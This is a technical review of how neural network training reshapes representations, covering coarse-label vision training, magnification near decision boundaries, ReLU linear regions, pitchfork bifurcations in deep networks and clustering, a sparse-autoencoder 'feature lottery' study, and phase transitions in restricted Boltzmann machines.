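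Coarse labels do better on a different test. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on about a million ImageNet photographs divided into only 2 to 64 classes. They created the classes by splitting the photographs at the median of each leading principal component of a pretrained network's representations. The pretrained network was usually CLIP (trained on images with their captions) or AlexNet. One component gives two classes, and each additional component doubles the number. For CLIP, the first split separates natural objects from manufactured ones. The main network they trained was similar to AlexNet, and they trained a comparison network with the same architecture and procedure on the usual 1,000 classes.

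The human data came from THINGS, for which 12,340 participants made about 4.7 million choices, each time picking the odd one out of three objects. Its creators used these choices to map the similarities among 1,854 kinds of object. Mehta and Bonner ranked pairs of objects by similarity in the human map and in each network, then measured how well the rankings agreed. They used 370 objects to choose the best layer of each network and the other 1,484 to calculate the network's score.

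The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network did. It also scored higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, although Mehta and Bonner did not test these differences for statistical significance. It agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network on 82% of the individual objects. Networks trained on coarse labels with only 10,000 photographs still did better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. The advantage also appeared in a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched activity in higher visual areas of human and macaque brains at least as well as the 1,000-class network did.

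With eight classes, labels derived from CLIP carry at most three bits per image, but the choice of classes draws on everything CLIP has learned. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes still agreed with human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network did, though slightly less well than the network trained on CLIP-derived classes. Classes from the WordNet dictionary helped only when there were at least ten of them. Coarse labels were not enough on their own, since classes based on raw pixels gave worse agreement with higher visual areas than an untrained network did.

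Coarse training also did more than discard the weaker directions of the 1,000-class representation. When Mehta and Bonner reduced both networks' representations to the same number of leading principal components, the coarse network still scored higher, from three components upwards. Plots of its representations showed broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles much more clearly.

The similarity test favors this kind of organization. Most of the roughly 1.1 million pairs formed from the 1,484 objects combine very different things, such as a gorilla and an engine. A network can therefore score well by arranging broad categories as people do, even if it represents the differences between similar animals poorly. The 82% figure has the same limitation, because each object's score compares it with all the others, not only with its closest relatives. So a finer representation does not always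 match human similarity judgments better, but this is weak evidence of how many kinds of object a coarse network can distinguish. Mehta and Bonner note that people also recognize objects at a much finer level, which must require further learning, and suggest training networks on broad categories first and narrower ones afterwards.

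## How training stretches space near decision boundaries

Training moves the representations of particular inputs apart or together, and it also changes how finely a layer represents the space between those inputs. The network's predicted class switches at the *decision boundaries* in this space. The two-point theory suggests that a classifier should stretch the space around these boundaries, where even similar inputs need different outputs, and can compress it elsewhere.

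### The Jacobian as a measure of resolution

Let $J$ be the Jacobian of a layer's representation with respect to the network's input. If the input changes by a small step $\delta$, the representation changes by about $J\delta$, and the squared length of that change is

$$\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta.$$

The matrix $J^\top J$, called a metric, therefore converts small distances between inputs into distances between their representations. The layer multiplies a small volume around the input by $\sqrt{\det(J^\top J)}$, the *magnification*. The magnification is the product of the stretch factors along the metric's principal directions. A layer that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a tenth has a magnification of 1.

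The simplest example is a single unit that outputs $\tanh(wx)$, with the sign of the output determining the class. The boundary is at $x=0$, and the magnification is the slope, $w\,(1-\tanh^2(wx))$. The table shows what happens if training raises $w$ from 1 to 5.

| Quantity | $w=1$ | $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the boundary, $x=0$ | 1 | 5 |
| Slope at $x=0.5$ | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Output gap between $x=-0.05$ and $x=0.05$ | 0.10 | 0.49 |
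| Output gap between $x=0.5$ and $x=0.6$ | 0.075 | 0.008 |

The two inputs that straddle the boundary end up about five times further apart, and the two on the same side about nine times closer together. The output runs from −1 to 1 for any positive $w$, so the slope integrates to 2 over the whole line, and a larger $w$ can raise it near the boundary only by lowering it elsewhere.

As with the cat and dog breeds, stretching can't overcome noise already present, but it helps against noise added later, such as rounding error. If the later noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the inputs 0.5 and 0.6 are easy to tell apart when $w$ is 1 but hard when $w$ is 5.

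### Magnification before and during training

Around 2000, Amari and Wu proposed improving the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, by expanding the space near its decision boundary. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023), Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues asked whether ordinary training makes neural networks do the same.

Before training, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights magnifies the space around an input by an amount that depends only on the input's distance from the origin, not on its distance from a decision boundary. Lazy learning leaves this geometry almost unchanged.

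There is much less theory about how the magnification changes during training. The linear networks for which exact solutions exist have the same Jacobian at every input, so they cannot stretch one place more than another. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues solved the case of a wide network with a quadratic activation function that fits a single training example, though they used Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. If the input (1, 1) has the target 0 and the network has 100 hidden units, their formula predicts that the average magnification falls by about 6% along the line from the origin through that input, but by only 1% at right angles to it. Even one example can therefore change the geometry far from itself, but this case is very different from a practical classifier.

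The rest of the evidence is experimental. In the simplest experiment, small networks learned to separate 400 points in a plane along a wavy boundary. Before training, the areas of highest magnification had no clear relation to the task. As the network's boundary bent into shape, peaks in magnification formed near it. These peaks followed the wave poorly in a network with five hidden units, but closely in one with 250. In these networks, magnification is high where at least two units with different weight directions are on the steep part of their activation curves. Training can therefore magnify a boundary by shifting the steep parts of many units towards it.

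For handwritten digits, they trained a network with 2,000 hidden units and measured the magnification along a path of blended images from a 7 to a 6. The magnification varied irregularly at first and later developed a bulge in the middle of the path, roughly where the predicted digit changed. However, most of the metric's stretch factors shrank over training. The bulge therefore shows that space was magnified more at the boundary than around it, but not necessarily more than before training.

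A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same contrast, which increased from the first block of layers to the last. The network also magnified the space near misplaced boundaries, but not the space between three correctly classified images of the same class, which strengthens the evidence that the boundary itself matters. Blended photographs are unrealistic inputs, but magnification was also higher on average for ambiguous digits from a generative model than for clean digits.

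A classifier's output almost has to change rapidly near a decision boundary, because the network must give confident and different answers on either side. These experiments also found rapid change in the hidden layers, in one case in a network trained without labels. A ResNet-34 trained with the self-supervised method Barlow Twins magnified the space near the boundaries of a linear probe fitted after training. The same architecture trained with SimCLR showed no clear pattern, perhaps because SimCLR rescales its vectors, which may make ordinary distances between them misleading.

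Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026) published the study in workshop proceedings under a new title, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*, with the same main conclusions. In an earlier workshop version, *Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations*, Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan had also claimed that training reduces curvature along boundaries. They later found that numerical errors had made the curvature values unreliable, but not the magnification values. The image experiments are limited mainly to lines and flat slices through spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It is still unknown whether magnification improves generalization, and it could make a network too sensitive to small changes in its input.

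### ReLU networks as patchworks of linear pieces

In a ReLU network, the Jacobian changes in jumps as units switch on or off. These switches divide the input space into *linear pieces*. Within each piece, the network computes one linear function plus a constant, so its Jacobian stays the same. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, but this describes what a network could do, not where training puts the pieces.

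A ReLU version of the steep tanh unit needs only two hidden units:

$$f(x) = 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.2) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2) - 1.$$

The function equals −1 up to $x=-0.2$, rises with a slope of 5, and equals 1 from $x=0.2$ on. Both kinks are close to the boundary, with a long flat piece on either side. The density of pieces measures how often the Jacobian changes, not how large it is. For example, a network that copied its input would have a single piece but would preserve every distinction between inputs.

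Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) introduced *local complexity* in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* to measure this density near a given input. They choose $P$ random directions at right angles to one another and move a distance $r$ from the input both ways along each, which gives the $2P$ corners of a small neighborhood. They then count the units in each layer that are on at some corners and off at others, because the switching surface of such a unit must cut through the neighborhood. Most of their experiments used $P = 25$ and $r = 0.005$.

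The number of cuts stands in for the number of pieces, which grows faster. Ten straight cuts can divide a flat area into as many as 56 pieces. Earlier layers also distort the neighborhood before it reaches later ones, though this distortion was small in the CIFAR-10 network for $r$ up to 0.014. In a small network where the pieces could also be counted exactly, the two measures changed similarly over training.

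### Pieces that gather at the boundary

Local complexity near the data typically fell at the start of training, rose until the network fitted its training images and then fell again. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the second fall began after about 10,000 steps. At about the same time, the network began to classify *adversarial examples* correctly. These are test images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 also became robust to adversarial examples long after it had learned to classify ordinary test images. Humayun and colleagues regard this delayed robustness as a form of grokking.

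Local complexity also fell around randomly chosen points, so the pieces had not simply spread out from the training images into the rest of the space. To locate the pieces, Humayun and colleagues calculated them exactly on flat slices through three training images. Late in training, the kinks were concentrated around the decision boundary, leaving large pieces around the images. In one network after 95,381 steps, two patches near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 pieces, while two patches of the same size farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. The slope was also highest near the boundary, which agrees with the magnification experiments.

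The "always" in the paper's title is too strong, because the pattern depends on the absence of batch normalization. This common technique rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images, which places the units' switching surfaces close to the data. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network, local complexity was higher, fewer pieces moved away from the data, and the delayed robustness did not appear. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalization trained on ImageNet, local complexity kept rising. The standard ResNet-34 design also includes batch normalization, so if Zavatone-Veth and colleagues left it in place, a network can magnify the space near its decision boundaries without moving its pieces away from the data.

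Nobody has explained why the pieces move so late. A network that approximates a function with linear pieces needs many of them where the function bends sharply, which in a classifier is at the boundary. But this would favor the same arrangement from the start. Humayun and colleagues claim that the movement causes grokking, which is also uncertain. The second fall always came before the delayed improvement, as their claim would predict, but another change in the network could cause both. The movement came later with more randomly labeled images and earlier with more correctly labeled ones.

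The contraction of classes may be a separate process, although it also makes a network less sensitive around its training images. Stronger weight decay made classes contract earlier in Sakamoto and Sato's grokking experiment, but it often, though not consistently, delayed or removed the second fall in local complexity. Humayun and colleagues leave the connection with neural collapse open.

### Losing pieces and losing detail

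De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, place these observations in a broader account. In the first phase, the network fits its training data by building a complicated function. In the second, slower phase, it discards details that don't matter for the task. They compare the second phase to *coarse graining* in physics, where researchers replace blocks of neighboring particles with their averages and keep only what affects the large-scale behavior.

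They propose three ways for pieces to disappear, which are easiest to picture with two straight switching lines on a square of possible inputs:

- The lines turn until they no longer cross inside the square, which leaves three pieces instead of four.
- One of two lines that don't cross moves out of the square, leaving two pieces instead of three. Its unit is then always on or always off.
- Two such lines merge, again leaving two pieces. Several units now switch at the same place.

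The third process would also create a sharp boundary, because many units could change the output at once. These mechanisms are still proposals, because de Mello Koch and Ghosh did not count pieces in their experiments. They trained small transformers on division modulo 96 and on the multiplication table of a permutation group, and estimated the mutual information between the inputs and the hidden layers. This information rose while the networks fitted the training data and fell later, as they generalized. In the division task, the training error was near zero after about 5,000 steps, but the network took about 100,000 to generalize.

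The fall in mutual information is hard to interpret. As explained earlier, if every input has its own vector, the true mutual information does not depend on how the vectors are arranged. A measured fall therefore depends on how finely the estimate distinguishes between vectors. It may well mean that the vectors for many inputs moved closer together, but it does not mean that the network lost all information about how those inputs differ.

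It is also unclear whether the total number of pieces falls. De Mello Koch and Ghosh argue that it does, while Humayun and colleagues mainly describe pieces that move. Both views are compatible with there being fewer pieces around the training images, and neither study counted the pieces in the whole input space. Even if the total did fall, that alone would not show that the network had lost detail, because a large linear piece can still preserve differences between inputs. The network loses resolution only if the slope within the piece is also small.

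### Gains and losses in one average

Training can raise a representation's resolution in some places and lower it in others, so whether it seems to have become finer can depend on the choice of test points. It may look coarser at the training images but finer along paths between classes. In language models, the Jacobian similarly peaks between some pairs of prompts, as a later section describes.

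An average over all inputs can also be misleading. As $w$ grows from 1 to 5, the tanh unit's average slope between $x=-1$ and $x=1$ rises from 0.76 to 1.00. This suggests the unit is about a third more sensitive, even though its slope has fallen on 70% of the interval.

Resolution can also differ between directions at the same input. An image may be far from any boundary along the straight line to another photograph but close to one in other directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured distances in many-dimensional subspaces and concluded that boundaries are close to the inputs within large parts of the space. The regions near the data and near the boundaries therefore partly overlap. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020)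 found that image classifiers are highly insensitive to features that do not help distinguish the classes.

Magnification combines all directions into one number, so it can miss differences between them. If training stretches the one direction that separates two classes tenfold and shrinks 511 others by 1% each, the magnification falls to about 6% of its earlier value, even though the classes have become much easier to tell apart.

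## How layers can come to separate inputs they used to merge

A deep network can greatly enlarge a small difference between two inputs even if each layer stretches it only modestly, because the effects multiply across layers. Ten layers that each double the difference enlarge it about a thousandfold, whereas ten layers that each shrink it by a fifth leave about a tenth of it. A modest change in the weights can therefore determine whether the network separates two inputs or merges them. In the simplest example, this change turns one attractor into two.

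### One layer applied ten times

Suppose a network has ten identical layers, each with a single unit that turns $x$ into $\tanh(gx)$, where the weight $g$ is the layer's gain. The network receives two inputs, +0.05 and −0.05.

With a gain of 0.8, both values shrink at every layer, and after ten layers their magnitude is about 0.005. With a gain of 2, the positive input grows to 0.10, 0.20, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85 over the first five layers, then levels off near 0.96. The negative input follows the same path with the opposite sign and levels off near −0.96.

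If every layer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the sign of the final value identifies the wrong input about 37% of the time when the gain is 0.8 and almost never when it is 2. So if training raises the gain from 0.8 to 2, the network stops confusing the two inputs. But if the inputs contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 16% of them start on the wrong side of zero and end near the wrong attractor.

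A gain of 2 also merges inputs on the same side of zero. The values 0.05 and 0.6 start 0.55 apart and end about 0.00002 apart, because both approach the same attractor.

Whether training raises or lowers the gain depends on the targets, as in the two-point theory. If the targets are 1 for the positive input and −1 for the negative one, a higher gain always brings the outputs closer to the targets, so gradient descent raises the gain. If both targets are 0, gradient descent lowers it. Learning is slow at first if the gain starts low, because the output is about 500 times less sensitive to a change in the gain when the gain is 0.5 than when it is 1.

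### The pitchfork bifurcation

The attractors are solutions of $x = \tanh(gx)$. Zero is always a solution, but it is stable only while the gain $g$ is at most 1. In that case $\tanh(gx) < gx \le x$ for every positive $x$, so positive values shrink towards zero, and by symmetry negative values rise towards it.

With $g > 1$, small values grow, because $\tanh(gx)$ is close to $gx$ when $x$ is small. Since tanh never exceeds 1, this growth is limited, and the layer leaves some positive value unchanged. There is only one such value, because the curve of tanh bends downwards for positive inputs, and positive values on either side move towards it. The negative side has a matching attractor, and zero has become the unstable boundary between the two basins.

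Just above $g = 1$, the approximation $\tanh(gx) \approx gx - g^3x^3/3$ gives the positions of the new attractors:

$$x^* \approx \pm\sqrt{\frac{3(g-1)}{g^3}}.$$

The two outer solutions start at zero and move apart quickly, reaching ±0.17 at a gain $g$ of only 1.01. A plot of the solutions against $g$ looks like a three-pronged fork, so mathematicians call the change a *pitchfork bifurcation*.

In a network with ten layers, the change is more gradual than the bifurcation suggests, because inputs don't have enough layers to reach the attractors:

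| Gain | Input 0.05 after ten layers | Attractor it approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A bias can prevent the separation even when there are two attractors. If each layer computes $\tanh(2x + 0.1)$, the boundary between the basins moves from zero to about −0.10. Both inputs are above it, so both end near the positive attractor. With a bias above about 0.53, the negative attractor disappears.

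Recurrent networks apply one map repeatedly. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) notes that they usually start with very small weights and few fixed points, and that the growth of these weights during training causes bifurcations. A pitchfork bifurcation also occurs in a three-neuron memory network in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025). The next section covers splitting observed in Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines.

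### Layers that differ from one another

The layers of an ordinary classifier or language model have different weights, so no point has to be an attractor for all of them. A threshold can still exist. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analyzed very wide networks in which every layer has its own random weights. The weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units in the previous layer. A small difference between two inputs has its squared length multiplied, on average, by

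$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\big\langle \phi'(h)^2 \big\rangle$$

per layer, where $\phi'(h)$ is the slope of the activation function at a unit's input $h$ and the brackets denote an average over units. When $\chi$ is below 1, nearby inputs merge with depth, and when it is above 1, they separate.

For tanh networks without biases, the threshold is $\sigma_w = 1$, the same as the threshold for the gain of the single unit. Biases raise the threshold because they push units towards the flat parts of tanh. In simulations with 1,000 units per layer, the similarity between two inputs typically took about 20 layers to settle.

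But above the threshold, these random networks separate every pair of nearby inputs instead of sorting inputs into two basins. After enough layers, all pairs have about the same similarity, so two pictures of one cat would differ as much as a picture of a cat and a picture of a ship. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows that in infinitely wide networks, similarities between inputs remain useful at arbitrary depth only at one critical combination of weight and bias variance. A useful classifier has to stretch some differences and shrink others, which random weights don't do. In trained language models, the closest counterpart to basins is the stable regions covered in a later section.

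The inputs must also differ at the start, though the difference can be tiny. With a gain of 2, each layer roughly doubles a small difference, so a pair a thousand times closer together than +0.05 and −0.05 needs about ten extra layers, provided that noise doesn't swamp the difference first.

### When one cluster centre becomes two

The same bifurcation occurs in clustering. Here the repeated map moves the cluster centres instead of the inputs, and the gain depends on how widely the data points are spread.

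A *Gaussian mixture* describes a cloud of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. In the simplest version, all clusters have the same variance, $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is called the precision. Each point belongs partly to every cluster, but more to those with closer centres, and the division becomes sharper as $\beta$ increases. Each centre then moves to the average of all the points, weighted by how much each point belongs to that cluster.

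Let the points lie symmetrically around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, and place two centres at $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. A point at $z$ gives the right-hand centre a share of $\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(\beta\varepsilon z)\big)$, so that centre moves to

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \big\langle z\tanh(\beta\varepsilon z)\big\rangle \approx \beta\sigma^2\,\varepsilon,$$

where the approximation holds for small $\varepsilon$. If $\beta\sigma^2$ is below 1, the centres merge at zero. If it is above 1, the merged state is unstable and the centres move apart. When half the points are at 1 and half at −1, the update is exactly $\varepsilon \to \tanh(\beta\varepsilon)$, the map from the ten-layer network.

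With $K$ centres in several dimensions, the loss (the negative log-likelihood of the data) has a curvature of

$$\frac{\beta}{K}\,(1-\beta\lambda_i)$$

at the merged state, for moving the centres apart along a principal direction with variance $\lambda_i$. The merged state is stable while all these curvatures are positive. The direction with the largest variance is the first to turn negative, at the *critical precision*

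$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

and the centres split along it.

Kenneth Rose and colleagues derived this threshold in 1990 in their work on *deterministic annealing*. The method starts with a precision low enough that all centres coincide and raises it slowly, so that clusters split one after another. Rose (1998) explains in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* that this helps the algorithm avoid poor solutions, because every point influences every centre at first. The 1998 review uses a temperature equal to $2/\beta$, so the split comes when the temperature is twice the largest variance.

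Four points at −2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 have a variance of 4.25, so the first split comes at a precision of about 0.24. Each half then contains two points with a variance of 0.25, so the second split comes at a precision of 4.

| Precision | Positions of the centres |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | all at 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.77 and 0.77 |
| 0.50 | −1.90 and 1.90 |
| 1 | −2.00 and 2.00 |
| 5 | −2.36, −1.64, 1.64 and 2.36 |

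The calculation of the second threshold relies on points in one half hardly affecting the centres in the other, which is true here because the halves are far apart. In general, later thresholds are approximate, as Rose noted in his doctoral thesis, *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*. *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (2020) also estimates them, using the largest variance within each subcluster.

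### A single broad cluster also splits

The first threshold depends only on the variance of the points, so a single bell-shaped cluster with a variance of 4.25 splits at the same precision as the four points, even though it contains no separate groups. *How Much Distribution Shift Can a Clustering Withstand?* (2026) also points out that the criterion involves only the covariance.

The distance between the centres is also an unreliable sign of separate groups. At very high precision, two centres end up at ±2.00 for the four points and at ±1.64 for the bell-shaped cluster, even though the cluster has no gap in the middle.

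A long interval before the next split is better evidence. For the four points, the precision has to rise 17-fold between the first split and the second. In one of Rose's examples, the data came from six round Gaussian clusters of equal variance. As the precision increased, the algorithm found first two clusters and eventually all six. At about 1.7 times that precision, the six had broken up into 19. Rose calls this an "explosion", and it happens because a round cluster has no preferred direction in which to split.

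### Tracking the threshold during training

As a network trains, the variance of its representations changes, and the critical precision changes with it. Fuming Yang's preprint *Feature Lottery?* (May 2026) proposes using this change to detect when concepts emerge. Yang attaches a Gaussian mixture, usually with ten centres, to the network's representations as a probe. The probe learns its centres and precision as the network trains, but its gradients do not reach the network.

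Yang then tracks the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$, which is the probe's precision multiplied by the largest variance of the representations and can be computed without labels. Yang defines a concept as emerging when this ratio passes 1, and interprets this as the first time the representations can be divided into clusters that match the classes. The derivation shows that merged centres become unstable at that moment, but it does not show that the clusters match the classes.

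The ratio is also almost certain to rise above 1 if the precision starts low. While all the centres coincide, the precision that best fits the data is the reciprocal of the average variance over all directions. At that precision, the ratio equals the largest variance divided by the average variance, which is above 1 unless the cloud has the same variance in every direction. In layer 6 of the small language model Pythia-160M, it is about 380. A probe can therefore cross the threshold just by learning the overall scale of the data.

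The ratio is high when one direction dominates the variance. Effective rank tends to be low in the same case, so the ratio may rise while the representation becomes coarser by that measure. The ratio can also rise because the vectors get longer. If every vector doubles in length, the largest variance quadruples, and so does the ratio until the probe's precision adapts, but the groups are no better separated relative to the spread within them.

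### Early winners in sparse autoencoders

Yang's main experiment concerns *sparse autoencoders*, which describe each activation vector of another network as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope each direction, called a feature or atom, represents something interpretable. Yang trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on layer 6 of Pythia-160M for 20,000 steps, allowing 64 active features per token.

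Yang measured a feature's purity by taking the 100 tokens that activated it most strongly and calculating the share that belonged to the most common part of speech among them. A feature that responds only to verbs has a purity of 1, while 100 random tokens give about 0.22. Yang then ranked the features by their purity at step 1,000, 5% of the way through training. At the end of training, the top tenth averaged 0.82 and the bottom tenth averaged 0.47.

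A feature's purity early in training helps predict its final purity. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero before about step 200, then rose to 0.16 at step 261, 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. The result held across three random seeds, for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features, for a second type of sparse autoencoder and for features that respond to rare or common tokens.

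Yang calls this a "feature lottery" and explains it with the bifurcation. At the threshold, all the centres become unstable together, and small random differences determine which way each one moves. If noise is weak enough, a centre keeps much of its initial direction. The theory predicts a positive correlation but not its size. Any learning process that changes features gradually could also produce one, so the result is weak evidence for this explanation. Yang dated the onset of the lottery to step 261 because a scatter ratio peaked then, not because the precision crossed its threshold.

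The outcome is less settled than the word "lottery" may suggest. A correlation of 0.41 explains only about 17% of the variation in the final ranks, and a feature can keep a high purity while changing from one part of speech to another. The experiment also doesn't show that the language model's representations became finer, because Yang froze the language model and trained only the autoencoder.

### Networks that start above the threshold

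When Yang attached the probe directly to Pythia's activations, the ratio was already about 13 at the first reading, so Yang could not observe a crossing. In a small language model that Yang trained from scratch, the ratio was similarly high before training, even when the probe had only one centre. A single centre can't split, so the high ratio in that case reflects only the variance.

Yang found a similar result in ResNet-18 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and DINO. For CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 50 in the untrained network, so by Yang's definition, concepts had emerged before training.

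Later changes in the ratio were also hard to interpret, because a higher ratio doesn't always mean better-separated classes. On CIFAR-100 with DINO, the ratio rose to about 1,200 around epoch 35 and then fell to about 40 by epoch 300. As it fell, the scatter within classes kept shrinking relative to the distance between them. Yang attributes the fall to the critical precision rising faster than the probe's own precision.

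As a control, Yang trained a network to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task that does not directly favor clusters. The ratio varied over a similar range to the other networks' but was only weakly related to the scatter of the classes. This supports the view that the ratio means little unless the training task favors clusters.

The ratio may still be useful as a warning that training has changed. Yang altered DINO in several ways. Two of the changes caused the ratio to depart from its normal course at epoch 2, about eight epochs before cluster accuracy clearly changed. However, final accuracy was lower than normal in one case (25% instead of 55%) and higher in the other (70%). Yang ran each version only once and chose the cutoffs after seeing the results.

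### Grokking long after the crossing

Yang also trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, using 30% of all possible sums as training data. The ratio passed 1 after about 37 steps, and the network had memorized its training data after about 250. With a weight decay of 1, it generalized to new sums only after about 8,900 steps, when its scatter ratio fell by about four orders of magnitude. Weaker weight decay barely affected the time of the crossing but greatly delayed generalization:

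| Weight decay | Steps until generalization (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0 | none within 50,000 steps |

The delay is roughly proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, which is close to the inverse relationship in Sakamoto and Sato's bound on how long within-class variance takes to shrink. The networks without weight decay crossed the threshold as early as the others and reached a higher final ratio than any network that generalized, so crossing the threshold is not enough for generalization. But Yang stopped training them after 50,000 steps, which is too early to conclude that they would never generalize, because the networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 took longer than that to generalize.

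According to Yang, the network becomes able to generalize at the crossing and then remains near an unstable state until weight decay moves it away. This explanation goes beyond the derivation, which describes an instability in the probe's centres, whereas weight decay acts on the network. After 100 steps the ratio was about 20, so each clustering update would multiply a small separation between the centres by about 20. The probe learns by smaller gradient steps, but the instability alone still doesn't explain a delay of thousands of steps. Yang infers the delay from the scatter of the network's representations, not from the distance between the probe's centres.

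The probe could not have caused the network to generalize, because the probe's gradients never reach the network. When Yang varied the number of centres from 2 to 50, the critical precision, the time of the crossing and the time of generalization all stayed the same. These checks do not show whether the variance the probe tracks has any causal role. To find out, researchers would have to change the largest variance during training while holding other factors constant, and test whether the network then separates its classes earlier or later.

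Yang's test with artificial data also shows that the centres can split beyond the threshold even when the data form a single round cluster. In that case they moved about 1/27 as far apart as with two clusters at the same ratio, and in a random direction. The difference may be smaller for an elongated cluster, which has a preferred direction. As the bell-shaped example showed, two centres in such a cluster can move almost as far apart as they do with two real groups.

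## Attractors that multiply during training in memory models and autoencoders

Some networks have attractors in the strict sense. A restricted Boltzmann machine passes activity back and forth between its two layers, and an autoencoder can take its own output as its next input. Researchers can run such a network until its state stops changing, and repeat this at each checkpoint to see whether new attractors appear.

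### Fixed points of a Boltzmann machine

A *restricted Boltzmann machine* (RBM) is a generative model, which means that it learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Its visible units hold an example, such as the pixels of an image, and its hidden units capture dependencies between the visible ones. Weights connect the two layers, but not units within the same layer. If we leave out biases, a joint state of visible units $v$ and hidden units $h$ has the energy

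$$E(v,h) = -\sum_{i,a} v_i W_{ia} h_a,$$

and the RBM generates each state with a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. Training changes each weight according to

$$\frac{dW_{ia}}{dt} = \langle v_i h_a\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_a\rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

A weight therefore grows if its two units agree more often on the training data than on examples the RBM generates, and it stops changing when the two averages match.

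An RBM generates examples randomly, but the average activity of a large RBM is predictable. The average activities of the visible units determine those of the hidden units, which then determine new visible averages. Repeating these two steps leads to a fixed point, and generated examples concentrate around each stable fixed point.

*Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) starts with an RBM that has a single hidden unit. The data cluster around a pattern $\xi$ of +1s and −1s and around its negative. Let $m$ be the average of $\xi_i v_i$ over the visible units, which is 1 when they match the pattern. Once the weights are aligned with the pattern and have size $w$, one round trip turns $m$ into $\tanh(w^2m)$. This is the pitchfork map from the previous section with a gain of $w^2$, so the RBM has one attractor until $w^2$ reaches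 1 and two afterwards.

Below the threshold, the weights grow exponentially at a rate equal to the square of the data's overlap with the pattern. With an overlap of 0.81, a weight that starts at 0.1 takes about 3.5 units of time to reach the threshold. Training ends with $w^2$ at about 1.4 and attractors at ±0.81, which match the two groups in the data.

### Two groups, then four

The second case has two correlated patterns, A and B. Suppose they agree on 75% of the units. The data form four groups, centered on A, B and their negatives. A and B are similar, and so are −A and −B.

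The strongest principal component of these data involves only the shared units, and the second involves only the others. Early in training, the weights along each component grow exponentially at these rates:

$$r^2\,\frac{1+\kappa}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad p^2\,\frac{1-\kappa}{2}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the correlation between the patterns (0.5 in this example), and $r$ and $p$ measure how reliably the data follow the patterns on the shared units and on the other units. If the data have little noise, $r$ and $p$ are close to 1 and the rates are about 0.75 and 0.25. The second component therefore takes about three times as long to grow from a small starting value.

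| Stage of training | Attractors | Shared units | Other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first split | 1 | undecided | undecided |
| Between the splits | 2 | match A and B, or −A and −B | undecided |
| After the second split | 4 | match A and B, or −A and −B | match one pattern of the pair |

Between the splits, each attractor is a compromise that matches neither pattern exactly. The weights along the first component have settled. The other 25% of the units are correlated with each other in the data but not yet in the generated examples, and this mismatch keeps the second component growing until both attractors split. Bachtis and colleagues expect the same cascade for any finite number of patterns. The variance of the data determines the order of the splits, as in deterministic annealing.

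Changing the temperature of a trained model has a similar effect, because a higher temperature makes the units respond more randomly. A network that stores A and B has one attractor above a temperature of 1.5, two between 0.5 and 1.5, and four below 0.5.

### Tests on genomes, digits and faces

Bachtis and colleagues then trained RBMs with many binary hidden units on human genetic data, MNIST digits and photographs of faces. The theory predicts that the first split in such an RBM will occur when the largest singular value of the weight matrix reaches 4, or slightly later if the units have biases. The split occurred at about 4.45 for the digits and 5.25 for the genetic data.

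The genetic data form clusters that correspond to the continents people come from. Bachtis and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from the RBM at several points in training. The examples first formed one round cloud, which split in two after the largest singular value passed 4. When the second singular value grew, the examples split again along another direction.

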